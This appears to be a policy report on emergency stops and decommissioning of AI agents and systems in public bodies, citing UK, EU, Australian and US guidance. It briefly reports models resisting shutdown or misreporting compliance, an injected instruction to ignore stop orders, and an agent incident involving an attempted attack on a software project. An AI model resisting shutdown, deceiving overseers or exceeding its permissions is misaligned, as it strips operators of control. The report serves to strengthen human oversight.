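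The advice was already behind practice when the agencies published it. They write on the document's first page that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". They also include controls for high-stakes actions, which an organisation that followed the advice strictly would never need. Their conclusion recommends beginning with low-risk tasks, which implies that others may follow. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate likewise told organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope.

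Governments are expanding their own use in the same way. GovTech's programming agents have moved beyond their first small group of users. Singapore's government has also worked with Google to test agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. One possible use was helping people apply for social assistance, which is a sensitive task. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. The tests ran in a sandbox, so they exposed the problem before the agent handled real applications.

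Cyber defence is the clearest exception to the advice on low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate believes agents could greatly strengthen defenders, and the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, from September 2026, encourages organisations to explore the possibilities. Both agencies helped write the advice, but a defensive agent will probably need access to sensitive logs and systems, so the advice works better as a starting point than as a permanent limit.

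The agencies do not define "low-risk", though even a starting point needs a definition. Booking a gym class would pass almost any risk assessment, but the assistant in the Australian case still harmed a stranger because it could make changes its task didn't require. Deployers should therefore judge an agent by the worst action its permissions allow. An agent that summarises meetings is low-risk if it can only read the transcript, but not if it can also send email from the director's account.

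Under a more practical test in the NCSC's May blog post, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. This test would rule out some uses that seem trivial and permit some important ones. For example, a hospital might let an agent disconnect an infected office laptop from the network overnight, since staff can reconnect it within minutes and waiting for approval could let the infection spread. But the agent should not be able to disconnect the server that holds patients' records.

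## How can a running system be stopped quickly without causing new harm?

An emergency stop has to be fast and leave the system in a safe state, in which neither the system nor anything that depends on it causes further harm. The safe state differs from system to system.

A deployer should define the safe state for each system before launch, because it is hard to work out during an incident. A parking chatbot is in a safe state once it is offline, if its web page shows a phone number. Taking a system offline is not enough if it sets the chlorine dose in a town's drinking water, because the water keeps flowing with nothing controlling the dose.

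### Stop provisions in law and guidance

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit legal provision for stopping a system. Under paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The lawmakers did not define a safe state, and they limited the duty to what is "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how elaborate the control must be. Under Article 26, the deployer has a separate duty to suspend a system that may be dangerous.

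NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for the voluntary US AI Risk Management Framework, sets out a result but not a method. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation has mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and its staff understand who is responsible. Superseding a system means bypassing it, for instance by sending its cases to staff. NIST suggests setting thresholds for a stop in advance, preparing backup systems and working out the effects upstream and downstream. This is the fullest official advice on the consequences of a stop. However, NIST covers temporary and permanent removal together, so its list of reasons for removing a system includes both sudden danger and the end of the system's life. NIST is now revising the framework.

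In Australia's addendum on agents, the Digital Transformation Agency says agencies "must" set minimum technical requirements for "kill switches", map them to operational controls and design fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks. It doesn't specify the minimum requirements, so two agencies could set very different ones. The original standard already advised business continuity plans and rollback, according to Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*.

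Turner reported that in August 2026 the NCSC told organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents. The NCSC added that, besides ending the AI process, the deployer may have to restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and its model.

In the UK Code of Practice, DSIT does not specify a stop control. It requires System Operators to design systems that withstand failure and to test their incident and recovery plans, and it recommends being able to restore a known good state. An organisation could do all of this and still have no quick way to switch the system off, unless its tests happened to cover shutdown.

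### How much happens before the halt?

The number of actions an agent completes before it stops depends on its speed and on three delays:

actions before the halt = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out)

Suppose a pensions office's agent updates members' records day and night, at two actions a second. One evening it starts overwriting correct bank details with wrong ones. The table shows how many actions it completes under different arrangements.

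| Arrangement | Actions per second | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Total delay | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice and ask a manager | 2 | 120 s | 60 s | 20 s | 200 s | 400 |
| Same, with a faster stop button | 2 | 120 s | 60 s | 2 s | 182 s | 364 |
| Same as the first, but with a cap on the agent's speed | 0.2 | 120 s | 60 s | 20 s | 200 s | 40 |
| Automatic trigger | 2 | 5 s | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 20 |

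A faster stop button prevents only 36 actions, because most of the delay comes before anyone presses it. Capping the agent's speed prevents 360 actions without better monitoring, but the agent's ordinary work then takes ten times as long.

Two hundred seconds is optimistic because it is only possible if somebody is watching and the manager answers the phone. If the manager is asleep and takes 20 minutes to reach, the system can take another 2,400 actions before anyone decides to stop it. Even the specialists at the AI Security Institute needed about an hour to contain their July incident.

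The formula counts all actions, many of which may be harmless. It also leaves out work the agent has already passed to other systems. If 150 bank changes are waiting in the payment system when the agent halts, they will still go through unless somebody cancels them.

### False alarms

An automatic trigger needs a signal that a computer can measure without asking the agent. In the pensions office, this could be the number of bank details changed per minute, a run of refused requests, or any attempt to open a decoy record that no genuine task would need. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with rules or a normal baseline, and having unusual patterns trigger alerts or pauses.

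The monitor will sometimes stop the agent when nothing is wrong. Suppose it checks the agent every five seconds and stops it by mistake once in 10,000 checks. A 30-day month has 518,400 checks, so there would be about 52 mistaken stops. If each restart takes 15 minutes, the office loses about 13 hours of service a month. If a real fault occurs once a month, only about one stop in 53 is justified, and staff may soon start restarting the agent without investigating.

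CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, power grids and factory machines. CISA and its partners in six other countries warn that false alarms in these systems can cause unnecessary downtime, distract operators and lead to further human error.

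The office could require two alarms in a row before the agent stops. This would add five seconds, so the agent would complete 30 actions instead of 20. It would also reduce false stops, to about one in 16 years if false alarms were independent of each other. The actual reduction would be much smaller because false alarms tend to come in runs. For example, a legitimate batch of 3,000 address changes could set off every check until it finished.

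It also helps to make the automatic response milder than a full stop. The monitor could block changes to bank details and call a staff member while the agent keeps answering questions. In a service where any interruption is dangerous, such as a hospital's patient monitoring, the trigger might only raise an alert and switch to a backup.

### Pausing, restricting and stopping

These responses remove different amounts of the system's power.

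| Response | What the deployer does | When it fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Prevents new actions but keeps the agent's memory, tasks and access | Staff need a few minutes to understand something odd | Queued work continues, and an intruder can still use the agent's credentials |
| Restrict | Removes some permissions, such as the right to change records | One function is faulty and people need the others | An intruder can use the remaining access, for instance to copy data |
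| Full stop | Ends the processes, revokes credentials and cuts connections | An attack is under way, or harm is spreading and nobody knows why | The service disappears and some tasks remain half-finished |

Staff can pause an agent when they suspect an error, but a full stop is better when they suspect an intruder. If they can't tell which it is, the better choice depends on what the agent can do and how easily they could reverse its actions. They should assume an attack and fully stop an agent that makes payments, while a pause will usually be enough for one that drafts replies for staff to check.

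Restricting an agent is easiest if the deployer has already given each of its functions separate credentials. If a single login covers everything, staff can't block payments without also blocking the enquiry service.

### Carrying out a full stop

Any trained member of the on-call team should be allowed to stop the agent without asking permission. The Digital Transformation Agency wants agencies to document how staff escalate problems, but escalation takes time, and the agent in the pensions office can take another 120 actions every minute. Managers should not penalise a stop made in good faith, and someone more senior should decide whether to restart the agent.

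Revoking credentials should come first, because this works even against copies of the agent that staff do not know about. Revocation may not take effect everywhere at once, because some services accept a digital token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. At two actions a second, a token with an hour left would allow 7,200 more actions, and one with five minutes left would allow 600. Short-lived credentials therefore make a stop faster, and they also make theft less useful.

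The next thing to stop is the scheduler, the software that starts an agent at set times or when a new task arrives. If staff end only the agent's current process, the scheduler may start another within seconds. Many hosting platforms also restart failed programs automatically, and they can restart an agent after an emergency stop as if it had crashed.

Staff then have to find any sub-agents, including some they may not know about. Searching for them one by one is slow, so the deployer should design the system to stop them as a group. The deployer can give each sub-agent credentials that stop working when the parent agent's do, and run the parent and all its sub-agents in one environment that staff can shut off.

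Next, staff hold the queue of pending actions rather than delete it, since it may contain genuine requests from pensioners as well as evidence of the fault. They can release the genuine requests later and cancel the rest.

Cutting the network then stops anything the earlier steps have missed. Breaking the link with the model, as the NCSC advises, prevents the agent from choosing its next action, but a program it has already launched may need no further instructions. If the agent wrote a script to update 10,000 records and started it, the script will continue until somebody ends it or cuts its connection to the database. Network isolation also protects outsiders. The most serious action in the July incident at the AI Security Institute was an attempted attack on an open-source software project, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

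Staff should preserve the evidence before they clean anything up. Switching off a virtual machine can erase its working memory, so it is often better to isolate the machine, copy its memory and then shut it down. The copying must not delay the isolation. They should also suspend the automatic deletion of logs, or the entries that explain the fault may be gone 30 days later. NIST recommends keeping this material for forensic, regulatory and legal review.

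In a well-designed system, one command revokes the credentials, halts the scheduler, holds the queue and cuts the network at the same time. A tired employee doing these steps from a checklist would take much longer than 20 seconds.

### Why the agent's cooperation must not matter

In experiments, some models have acted to avoid being shut down, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists misrepresenting actions to avoid shutdown as a deceptive behaviour. A deployer must therefore be able to stop an agent that ignores a shutdown order or falsely reports that it has complied.

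More ordinary problems also justify the same design. An agent in the middle of a long command may not read a new message until the command ends. It may have lost a rule such as "stop when the operator tells you" when its context was compressed. An attacker may have inserted text telling it to ignore such messages. Typing "stop" into the chat is reasonable to try with a slow or confused agent, but it works only if the agent reads the message and complies.

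The shutdown control should sit in accounts and machines that the agent can't change. The agent should have no permission to edit the trigger, restart its own process, issue new credentials or turn off the monitor. Staff should also confirm the stop from outside the agent by checking that database changes and network traffic have ended. If the agent's status page shows "stopped" while the database is still recording changes, the database is the better evidence.

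### Half-finished work and dependent services

Stopping an AI system partway through a task can leave things worse than if it had finished or never started. For example, an agent at a pension office that is moving a pensioner to a new bank account might delete the old details, enter the new ones and then release the next payment. If it is stopped after deleting the old details but before entering the new ones, the office has no account on record and the pensioner receives nothing.

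Databases have long handled this with atomic transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the stop interrupts a transaction, the database restores the old account details. This works well inside one database but is difficult across several organisations, since the office can't undo a payment that the bank has already processed.

When a task spans several systems, the agent's software should record each step before and after it happens, in a journal that survives the stop. Staff can then see which tasks to finish and which to reverse. Each payment also needs a unique reference that the bank recognises. Without one, an agent that restarts and finds no confirmation may make the same payment twice.

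Operators can also let the agent finish its current task before halting it, with a time limit of perhaps 30 seconds. This prevents many half-finished records if the fault is minor. It is the wrong choice during an attack, because the current task may be causing the harm.

When an AI system is stopped, the services that depend on it can either halt or carry on without it. Engineers call these failing closed and failing open. Suppose a pension office uses a fraud model to score every change of bank account before the next payment goes out. If the model stops and the payment system fails closed, it holds every payment that lacks a score, and thousands of pensioners may go unpaid. If it fails open, it sends every payment, and thieves can change account details without a check. The office could avoid both results with a simple rule that pays people whose bank details have not changed for a year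 and sends the other cases to staff.

Writing such a rule requires knowing what depends on the model. CISA asks operators to list both their AI components and the components that rely on AI, and NIST recommends examining the effects of a stop upstream and downstream. In the pensions office, the upstream effect is that new requests keep arriving with nothing to handle them.

The manual service also needs enough staff. If the agent normally makes 1,200 changes a day and six employees can each make 50, the backlog grows by 900 a day. Staff will have to start with urgent cases, such as people who have received no payment at all, so someone must decide in advance how to identify these cases. If the manual service can cope for only two days, the deployer has that long to repair the system or find more staff.

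### When the system controls physical equipment

When an AI system controls physical equipment, its designers have to find a safe state for the whole process, which may mean stopping the AI while the equipment keeps running. Cutting the power usually makes a conveyor belt safe, but shutting off a cooling pump can destroy the machine it cools.

If the AI controlling the chlorine system halts and the pump stays at its last setting, a dose that was right at midnight, when little water was flowing, may be much too low at seven in the morning. CISA recommends mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual operation. Here a conventional controller could take over, measuring the flow and adjusting the dose by a fixed formula. It might use more chlorine than the AI, but engineers would know how it behaves.

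CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI system, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a safety or performance limit. An independent chlorine sensor could provide the signal, because a fault in the AI could also disable a trigger that relied only on the AI's own estimate of the dose.

The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also ask operators to add the new ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

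Manual operation may be less safe than it appears. CISA warns that people who rely on an AI for years can lose the skill to run the plant without it. An operator who last set a chlorine dose by hand three years ago is a poor backup. Regular shifts without the AI would maintain the skill but would reduce efficiency somewhat.

### Stops that only a supplier can carry out

A deployer that hosts its own agent controls every part of stopping it. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the deployer can revoke the access it has granted, block the supplier's connections and tell staff to stop using the product. But the deployer can't end the supplier's process, find sub-agents on the supplier's machines or recall data the agent has already copied there.

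Waiting for the supplier to stop an agent can allow a lot of damage. If a support desk promises to respond within four hours, an agent acting twice a second could complete 28,800 actions in that time. The deployer's part of the shutdown should therefore be enough to protect its own systems. In practice, this means giving a supplier's agent only credentials that the deployer can cancel itself.

For industrial equipment with built-in AI, CISA recommends agreeing on the conditions for switching AI features on or off, with the operator in control. It also suggests asking whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. A pump that needs the vendor's cloud service to run has no safe state if the operator cuts that connection.

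DSIT recommends that cloud contracts support the Code's requirements, including its requirement for tested incident plans. A useful contract would include an emergency contact available at any hour, a maximum time for halting the deployer's agents, a duty to preserve logs and a right to test the procedure. It should also cover stops by the supplier, which may withdraw a model without notice if it finds a dangerous flaw. The deployer will then need the same manual service as if it had stopped the system itself.

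### Rehearsing the stop

DSIT doesn't prescribe how, or how often, to test incident and recovery plans. A tabletop discussion can reveal gaps such as a missing phone number for the supplier, but only a live exercise can reveal that the scheduler restarts the agent after a shutdown.

The pensions office could first practise the stop on a test copy of the agent with made-up records. Staff would trigger a fault without telling the on-call team when, then measure how long the team takes to detect it, decide to stop the agent and carry out the stop. They would count the actions the agent takes after the stop order, look for sub-agents still running, test whether the revoked credentials still work and check every half-finished record. Later they could stop the live agent at a quiet time and run the manual service for a whole day, because a one-hour exercise will not reveal a growing backlog.

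The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. To test the stop procedure, they could disable the monitor or the main administrator's account. If either failure prevents the stop, the deployer needs a second way to stop the system, such as a network switch that a different team controls.

A few successful rehearsals are limited evidence that a stop control works. A control that fails one time in four would pass ten rehearsals in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The deployer should vary the exercises and repeat them after each change to the agent's tools, model or hosting, since any of these changes could create a process that the old procedure doesn't stop.

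### Restoring a good version and deciding whether to restart

Rolling back an agent has to cover its instructions, tools, permissions and memory as well as its model. If a malicious email planted a false rule in the agent's memory two weeks ago, restoring last night's backup will bring the rule back. Staff have to find out when the problem began before they choose a backup, which is another reason to preserve the logs.

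The Digital Transformation Agency describes the aim as restoring the "last known safe state", but restoring the agent doesn't undo its actions. The 400 actions in the pensions office have changed real records, and some may have sent money to the wrong accounts. Restoring the whole database from the previous day would also erase the correct changes that staff and pensioners have made since. The office needs a list of everything the agent changed, with the old values, so that staff can reverse the wrong changes individually. This could take weeks if the agent shares a login with everyone else.

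Pressure to restart a stopped system grows with the backlog. NIST recommends finding the root cause and setting criteria for returning a system to use. The pensions office could require that staff can reproduce the fault, that the repaired version passes the same test, and that a new trigger would catch a recurrence. The European Commission's text of Article 26(5) has no test for when a deployer may resume using a suspended system, so the deployer should write its own criteria before an incident, when there is no backlog.

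When the agent returns, it should start at a lower level of autonomy, for instance by proposing changes for staff to approve. If staff can't find the cause, or the supplier can't fix it, the office should keep the manual service and consider retiring the agent.

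## How is an AI system closed down for good?

A deployer may retire an AI system because a better product has replaced it, because nobody can fix a fault, or because its supplier has withdrawn the model. The deployer then has to remove the data, copies and access rights that an emergency stop leaves in place, and find another way to do the system's work. There is little official guidance on this. The Five Eyes advice on agents ends with the operation stage, and the UK Code of Practice has only two provisions on retirement, but Australia's technical standard has a full decommissioning stage.

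### Principle 13 of the UK Code

DSIT added Principle 13 after its consultation, so the high levels of support in the consultation cover only the other 12 principles. It added the principle partly because the UK had supported a Council of Europe declaration that refers to the OECD's definition of the AI lifecycle. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* already had a part on end of life.

Under provision 13.2, a Developer or System Operator that decommissions a model or system "shall" involve Data Custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". DSIT does not explain which data is "applicable". It also does not mention credentials, connections, users or dependent services in the provision, so a deployer could comply with 13.2 and still leave behind a working key to its payroll database.

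Provision 13.1 is harder to follow. It requires an organisation that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model to "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, this means that a health agency giving a triage model to a hospital must destroy the model it is handing over. DSIT may have meant that the agency should delete its own copy afterwards, but that reading makes no sense if the two bodies share ownership and both keep using the model.

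DSIT says it aims to prevent security problems from passing from one AI system to another, but disposal does little to achieve this. If the model contains a hidden trigger, the hospital receives the trigger along with the weights, whatever the agency does with its own copy. Testing the model before the transfer would help more.

The European version, ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), doesn't answer the question. It repeats the instruction and corrects only the sentence after it, adding the missing "against" to DSIT's statement that disposal would "protect AI security issues".

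The implementation guides are more helpful. In ETSI's *TR 104 128* (2025), the chatbot example calls for procedures for "securely transferring or deleting" fine-tuning data, and the UK government's guide uses the same words. The consultancy Management Solutions, in *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, also reads the end-of-life requirements as "secure disposal or transfer". The sensible interpretation is that an organisation should transfer the assets securely and delete any copies it has no reason to keep. However, the guides give examples, not requirements. ETSI published its guide seven months before the standard, so it had time to correct the provision.

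Both guides also give Data Custodians a larger role than the Code does. The Code only requires organisations to "involve" them, but in the guides' chatbot example the custodians must actively approve every deletion or transfer. A chatbot that searches a whole department's files may have several custodians, such as one for personnel records and another for legal advice.

### Australia's decommissioning stage

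The most detailed official instructions for decommissioning an AI system are the three statements and seven criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025).

| Statement | Criterion | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| 40. Create a decommissioning plan | 142 | List the components it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and give the reason |
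| | 143 | Analyse the effects on operations, stakeholders and legal duties, and identify alternatives that keep the service going |
| | 144 | Tell staff, partners and users about the schedule, the reasons and the replacement |
| 41. Shut down the AI system | 145 | Keep compliance records |
| | 146 | Disable the computing resources dedicated to the system |
| | 147 | Wipe or repurpose those resources, and end cloud services so that no data remains |
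| 42. Finalise documentation and reporting | 148 | Record the process, decisions and lessons, and send stakeholders a final report |

All seven criteria use "must", although the Digital Transformation Agency only encourages agencies to apply the standard. Unlike Principle 13, criteria 143 and 144 deal with the people and services that depend on the system. But the statements do not mention revoking credentials or deleting trained weights.

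Two of the criteria also conflict if taken literally. Criterion 145 requires agencies to preserve "any records related to an AI system", which could include every conversation with a chatbot. Criterion 147 requires them to leave no data in the cloud. An agency can satisfy both by moving the records it needs to an archive before it deletes anything. It should take the same care with AI agents, because under the Digital Transformation Agency's addendum, agencies should remove or repurpose each agent's logs, some of which may be compliance records.

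Much of this work is easier if the deployer plans it before launch, partly because a deployer that is already leaving a supplier has little leverage to negotiate a deletion clause. Greenberg reports in *NCSC Issues New Decommissioning Guidance for Digital Assets* that the NCSC wants organisations to consider decommissioning when they buy an asset. The Australian standard includes a criterion on planning how to archive and destroy data. Its monitoring stage also includes checks that the supplier does not use agency data to improve its products, and that authorised users can completely delete their inputs and outputs.

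### Finding every copy

Greenberg says a decommissioning plan should begin by finding and valuing the assets. The inventory the Code requires is a good start, but it may omit copies that staff made for a test and forgot.

| Item | Where copies may be | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Laptops, shared folders, contractors who labelled the data | Return it to the Data Custodian or delete it |
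| Fine-tuned weights | Model registries, test servers, the supplier's platform | Delete every version, including failed experiments |
| Search indexes | Live and test databases, temporary stores | Delete the index but leave the original documents |
| Prompts and settings | Code repositories, monitoring tools | Archive one copy without passwords and delete the rest |
| Logs | Security tools, dashboards, the supplier's servers | Separate what the organisation must keep, then delete the rest |
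| Backups | Shared backup systems, other sites | Let them expire, or destroy their encryption key |
| Credentials | Code, staff computers, scheduled jobs | Revoke them and confirm that they no longer work |
| Connections | Firewall rules, plugins, web addresses, other services | Remove them at both ends |
| Supplier's copies | The model provider, the hosting company, subcontractors | Obtain written confirmation of deletion |

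A department should protect and delete a search index as carefully as the documents it was built from. Indexes are easy to overlook because they look like technical files, but they usually contain the documents' text. To build one, software splits documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Even if the index does not store the text, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct short passages from these numbers.

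If the department gives up a cloud server but leaves the chatbot's web address pointing to it, an attacker may be able to claim that location and put up a fake chatbot under a government address.

The team can find services that still use the system by watching its network traffic for a month. This will miss a report that runs once a year, so the team should also search the organisation's code for the system's address. It can then switch the system off for an hour during a working day and see who reports a problem.

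### Wiping the storage

Deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it, so recovery software may still find the contents. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises three stronger methods in the US guidance:

- **Clear** overwrites the storage that users can reach, which protects against casual recovery.
- **Purge** uses more advanced techniques to defeat a laboratory attack.
- **Destroy** makes the device itself unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

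The second revision of that guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. NIST's announcement bulletin of the same name describes a shift from hands-on decisions about wiping to a programme for the whole organisation. The revision also removes most of the technical detail and, for most techniques, refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications or another standard that the organisation has approved (NIST, 2025). The UK government's guide and TR 104 128 both still cite the 2014 version, so a deployer that copies their references into a contract will point its supplier to superseded instructions.

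NIST kept and expanded its guidance on cryptographic erase, which means destroying the key to encrypted data. It is often the only practical way to erase data in the cloud, because a department cannot shred disks that belong to its supplier and hold other customers' files.

Cryptographic erase works only if the data was encrypted from the start and no copy of the key survives. The system also needs its own key. If a chatbot's index shares a key with the department's other files, destroying the key would make those files unreadable too. The deployer therefore has to choose this method when it sets the system up.

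### What a model retains from deleted data

Deleting the training data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. During training, each example slightly adjusts many of the model's weights, and later examples adjust the same weights again. No single part of the model corresponds to one person's record, so engineers can't remove the record by erasing that part. The model may still reproduce some of the deleted text or reveal that someone's record was in the data.

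The surest remedy is to delete the trained weights. If the organisation wants to keep using the model, it can go back to a version that was never trained on the data and retrain from there without it. "Unlearning" methods instead adjust the existing weights to weaken the influence of particular examples. They take less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that none of that influence remains.

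How the deployer added its data makes a large difference:

- **Retrieval:** Once staff delete the index, the model can no longer retrieve the documents.
- **A separate adapter:** Some fine-tuning methods store what the model learned in a small extra file. Deleting every copy of that file leaves the original model, provided that nobody has merged the two.
- **Full fine-tuning:** The new information is spread through the weights, so the deployer has to delete the whole fine-tuned model.

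An organisation may also need to delete some of a system's data while the system is still running. ETSI notes that a system containing personal data may need a way to delete some of it and update the model when a person exercises the right to be forgotten. An organisation that cannot do this with a fine-tuned model may have to retire the model earlier than planned.

### Delete or keep?

Privacy and security both favour deletion, as they do for the logs of a running system. Several other duties require the organisation to keep material:

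- **Public records:** UK departments must select records of lasting value for permanent preservation, which is impossible if they have already wiped them. It is also a crime to destroy information to avoid releasing it after a freedom of information request.
- **The EU AI Act:** The six-month minimum for a high-risk system's automatic logs, once it applies, will cover entries from the system's last day, so the logs will normally outlive the system. Other law, especially data protection law, can override the minimum.
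- **Appeals and litigation:** A person may challenge a decision after the system that influenced it has closed, and a court may order the organisation to disclose evidence.

The official guides do not resolve these conflicts. In ETSI's chatbot example, the organisation keeps a log of chat metadata, such as times and session numbers, for one year. When it decommissions the chatbot, it deletes "all conversation logs". ETSI does not say whether this includes metadata less than a year old.

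ETSI says that it must not be possible to reinstate a retired system, but the NCSC's *Decommissioning assets* advises organisations to keep backups for a period, in case they have to reverse the decommissioning or meet a legal duty. An organisation can do both by keeping the backups until a fixed date, then destroying them and anything else that could be used to restore the system.

For each item, the deployer can ask four questions in order:

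1. Does a law, court case, information request or open complaint cover it? If so, keep the part that is covered.
2. Can anyone still challenge a decision that the system influenced? If so, keep what that person or a reviewer would need.
3. Would a less sensitive record serve the same purpose? If so, keep that one instead.
4. If there is no reason to keep it, delete it on the planned date.

Everything the deployer keeps should have an owner, a written reason, restricted access and a deletion date, because without one, temporary storage tends to become permanent.

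The hardest decision is how long to keep the trained weights. Suppose a model helped officials to refuse benefit claims, claimants have 12 months to appeal, and an appeal takes up to eight months. The department may need evidence for 20 months after the last decision. It could keep the weights offline for that long, along with the software and settings needed to run them. Or it could keep a record of each decision's inputs, score and reasons, and delete the weights sooner. The second option exposes less data and is probably enough for most individual appeals, but an expert could not change the inputs and rerun the model to test whether it treated disabled claimants differently. If a discrimination claim is likely, the department should keep the weights.

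### When the supplier retires the model

A supplier may retire a hosted model on a date the deployer did not choose. Suppliers' published notice periods range from at least 60 days, which Anthropic has promised for publicly released models, to at least six months, which Amazon has promised for models on its Bedrock platform. Suppliers can change these policies unless a contract fixes the notice period. The UK government says in its implementation guide that platforms should notify customers before decommissioning a public language model service, but it does not suggest how much notice to give.

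Even 60 days can be too short. If choosing a replacement takes two weeks, a full evaluation takes six and a gradual move takes three, the deployer needs 77 days and will be 17 days late. The deployer also has to repeat any fine-tuning, because it does not carry over to the new model. It therefore needs to keep the fine-tuning data for as long as the service continues, even if the supplier holds the only copy of the weights.

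When an embedding model is withdrawn, the deployer has to convert every document again with a new model before its search will work, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. Converting two million passages at 100 a second takes under six hours. Testing whether the new index finds the right documents will take much longer.

The recovery plan in ETSI's chatbot example includes a second provider, a local model and, if neither is available, scripted replies. A scripted reply that directs staff to a helpdesk offers limited help, but it is more useful than an error message.

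When a supplier retires a model, deployers lose access to it, but their prompts, uploaded files and logs may remain on the supplier's servers. Deployers still have to ask the supplier to delete this data as part of their own decommissioning.

Suppliers may also keep the model itself. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models for research, some users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. This is almost the opposite of the Code's emphasis on disposal, although 13.2 does not rule it out because DSIT does not list weights among the things to delete. Preservation could help investigators examine an old model's behaviour years later, but the supplier has to protect the weights from theft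 for as long as it keeps them. It also gives customers no right to use the model again.

### Retiring a chatbot that searches internal documents

Suppose a department's chatbot answers questions from 4,000 staff by searching 60,000 internal documents. It uses a supplier's model, which the department fine-tuned on 3,000 old helpdesk answers. The department has bought office software with its own search assistant, so it no longer needs the chatbot. In the plan below, day 0 is the day staff lose access to the chatbot.

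| Day | Step | Owner | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | Approve the retirement and pause automatic deletion of logs | Senior responsible owner | Signed decision with reasons |
| −55 | List the components, copies and dependent services | Service manager | Inventory checked against bills and network logs |
| −45 | Tell staff when the chatbot will close and what will replace it | Service manager | Copy of the notice |
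| −30 | Decide what to keep, and restart automatic deletion for the rest | Records manager, Data Custodians and lawyers | Signed list with deletion dates |
| −7 | Test restoring the chatbot from backup | Technical lead | Test report |
| 0 | Close the chatbot and revoke its access to other systems | Technical lead and security team | Old credentials fail when tested |
| 30 | Archive the chosen records, then delete the index, prompts, logs and local copies of data | Technical lead, with the custodians' approval | Deletion logs and searches that find nothing |
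| 31 | Delete the supplier's copies, including the fine-tuned model, then close the account | Commercial lead and technical lead | Supplier's written confirmation |
| 120 | Check that the last backups have expired | Infrastructure manager | Report from the backup system |
| 121 | Issue the final report | Senior responsible owner | Report and updated asset register |
| 365 | Delete the remaining metadata | Records manager | Final entry in the report |

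The inventory shows that a form for reporting broken equipment uses the chatbot's index to suggest answers, so the form would have stopped working on day 30. The service manager arranges for it to use the new search assistant instead. The inventory also shows that the index contains 61,200 documents, including 1,200 that staff had deleted from the department's files but nobody had removed from the index. The records manager checks whether any of these 1,200 is the last copy of a record that the department should have kept.

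The records manager then goes through the four questions with the lawyers and custodians. An employee has filed a grievance after relying on the chatbot's wrong advice about parental leave, so the department keeps the 12 conversations involved until the case ends. It deletes the text of all the others but keeps their metadata for a year, in case investigators later discover a security breach. It archives one copy of the system prompt, without passwords or internal addresses, because the prompt helps explain why the chatbot answered as it did. The 60,000 original documents stay where they are, since they belong to the business teams and only the chatbot's copies are due for deletion.

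The order of the steps matters. The team archives records before it deletes anything. It revokes the chatbot's credentials on day 0 but keeps one administrator's login to the supplier's platform, because it needs that login to delete the fine-tuned model and check that it is gone. Closing the supplier's account too early is an easy mistake, and it would also leave the team unable to do either.

The rollback period lasts for 30 days after closure. If the new search assistant fails in the second week, the team can restore the chatbot with new credentials. The NCSC recommends testing at least the key parts of a rollback plan before decommissioning begins, and including configuration data, firewall rules and network diagrams in the backup. Professional Security's *NCSC guidance on decommissioning* lists risks of poor decommissioning, including exposed data, disruption to the organisation and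 being unable to return to a known safe state.

The department makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 90 days. The last backup made before the index is deleted on day 30 will therefore exist until about day 120. If somebody restores a backup that contains the index, the index will come back, so the infrastructure manager needs a note to delete it again.

It is harder to prove that no copies remain than to prove that a deletion step was carried out. Before closure, the team can add a document containing a unique nonsense phrase to the index and ask the chatbot about it. After the deletion, the team searches for the phrase in databases, logs and test servers. A match means a copy was missed, but finding none is evidence only about the places searched. The team can also check a month of network logs for attempts to reach the supplier's model.

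The supplier's letter confirming deletion is weaker evidence, because the department usually can't inspect the supplier's servers. The letter should at least identify the fine-tuned model and the uploaded files, give the deletion dates for live copies and backups, and cover subcontractors. An audit right in the contract would let the department check a confirmation it doubts.

The final report contains the decision, the inventory, the approvals, the proof of each deletion and the lessons learned, in line with Australia's criterion 148. It should describe the deleted material by type, quantity and date without reproducing it, or the report will become another copy to protect. On day 121 it still lists two open items, the metadata and the grievance conversations, each with an owner. The records manager closes the metadata item on day 365 and the grievance item when the grievance and any appeal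 are over.

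## How far have public bodies put the principles into practice?

Most figures on uptake are counts of AI tools or published documents, and few measure whether anyone tested a system properly, supervised it or could have stopped it.

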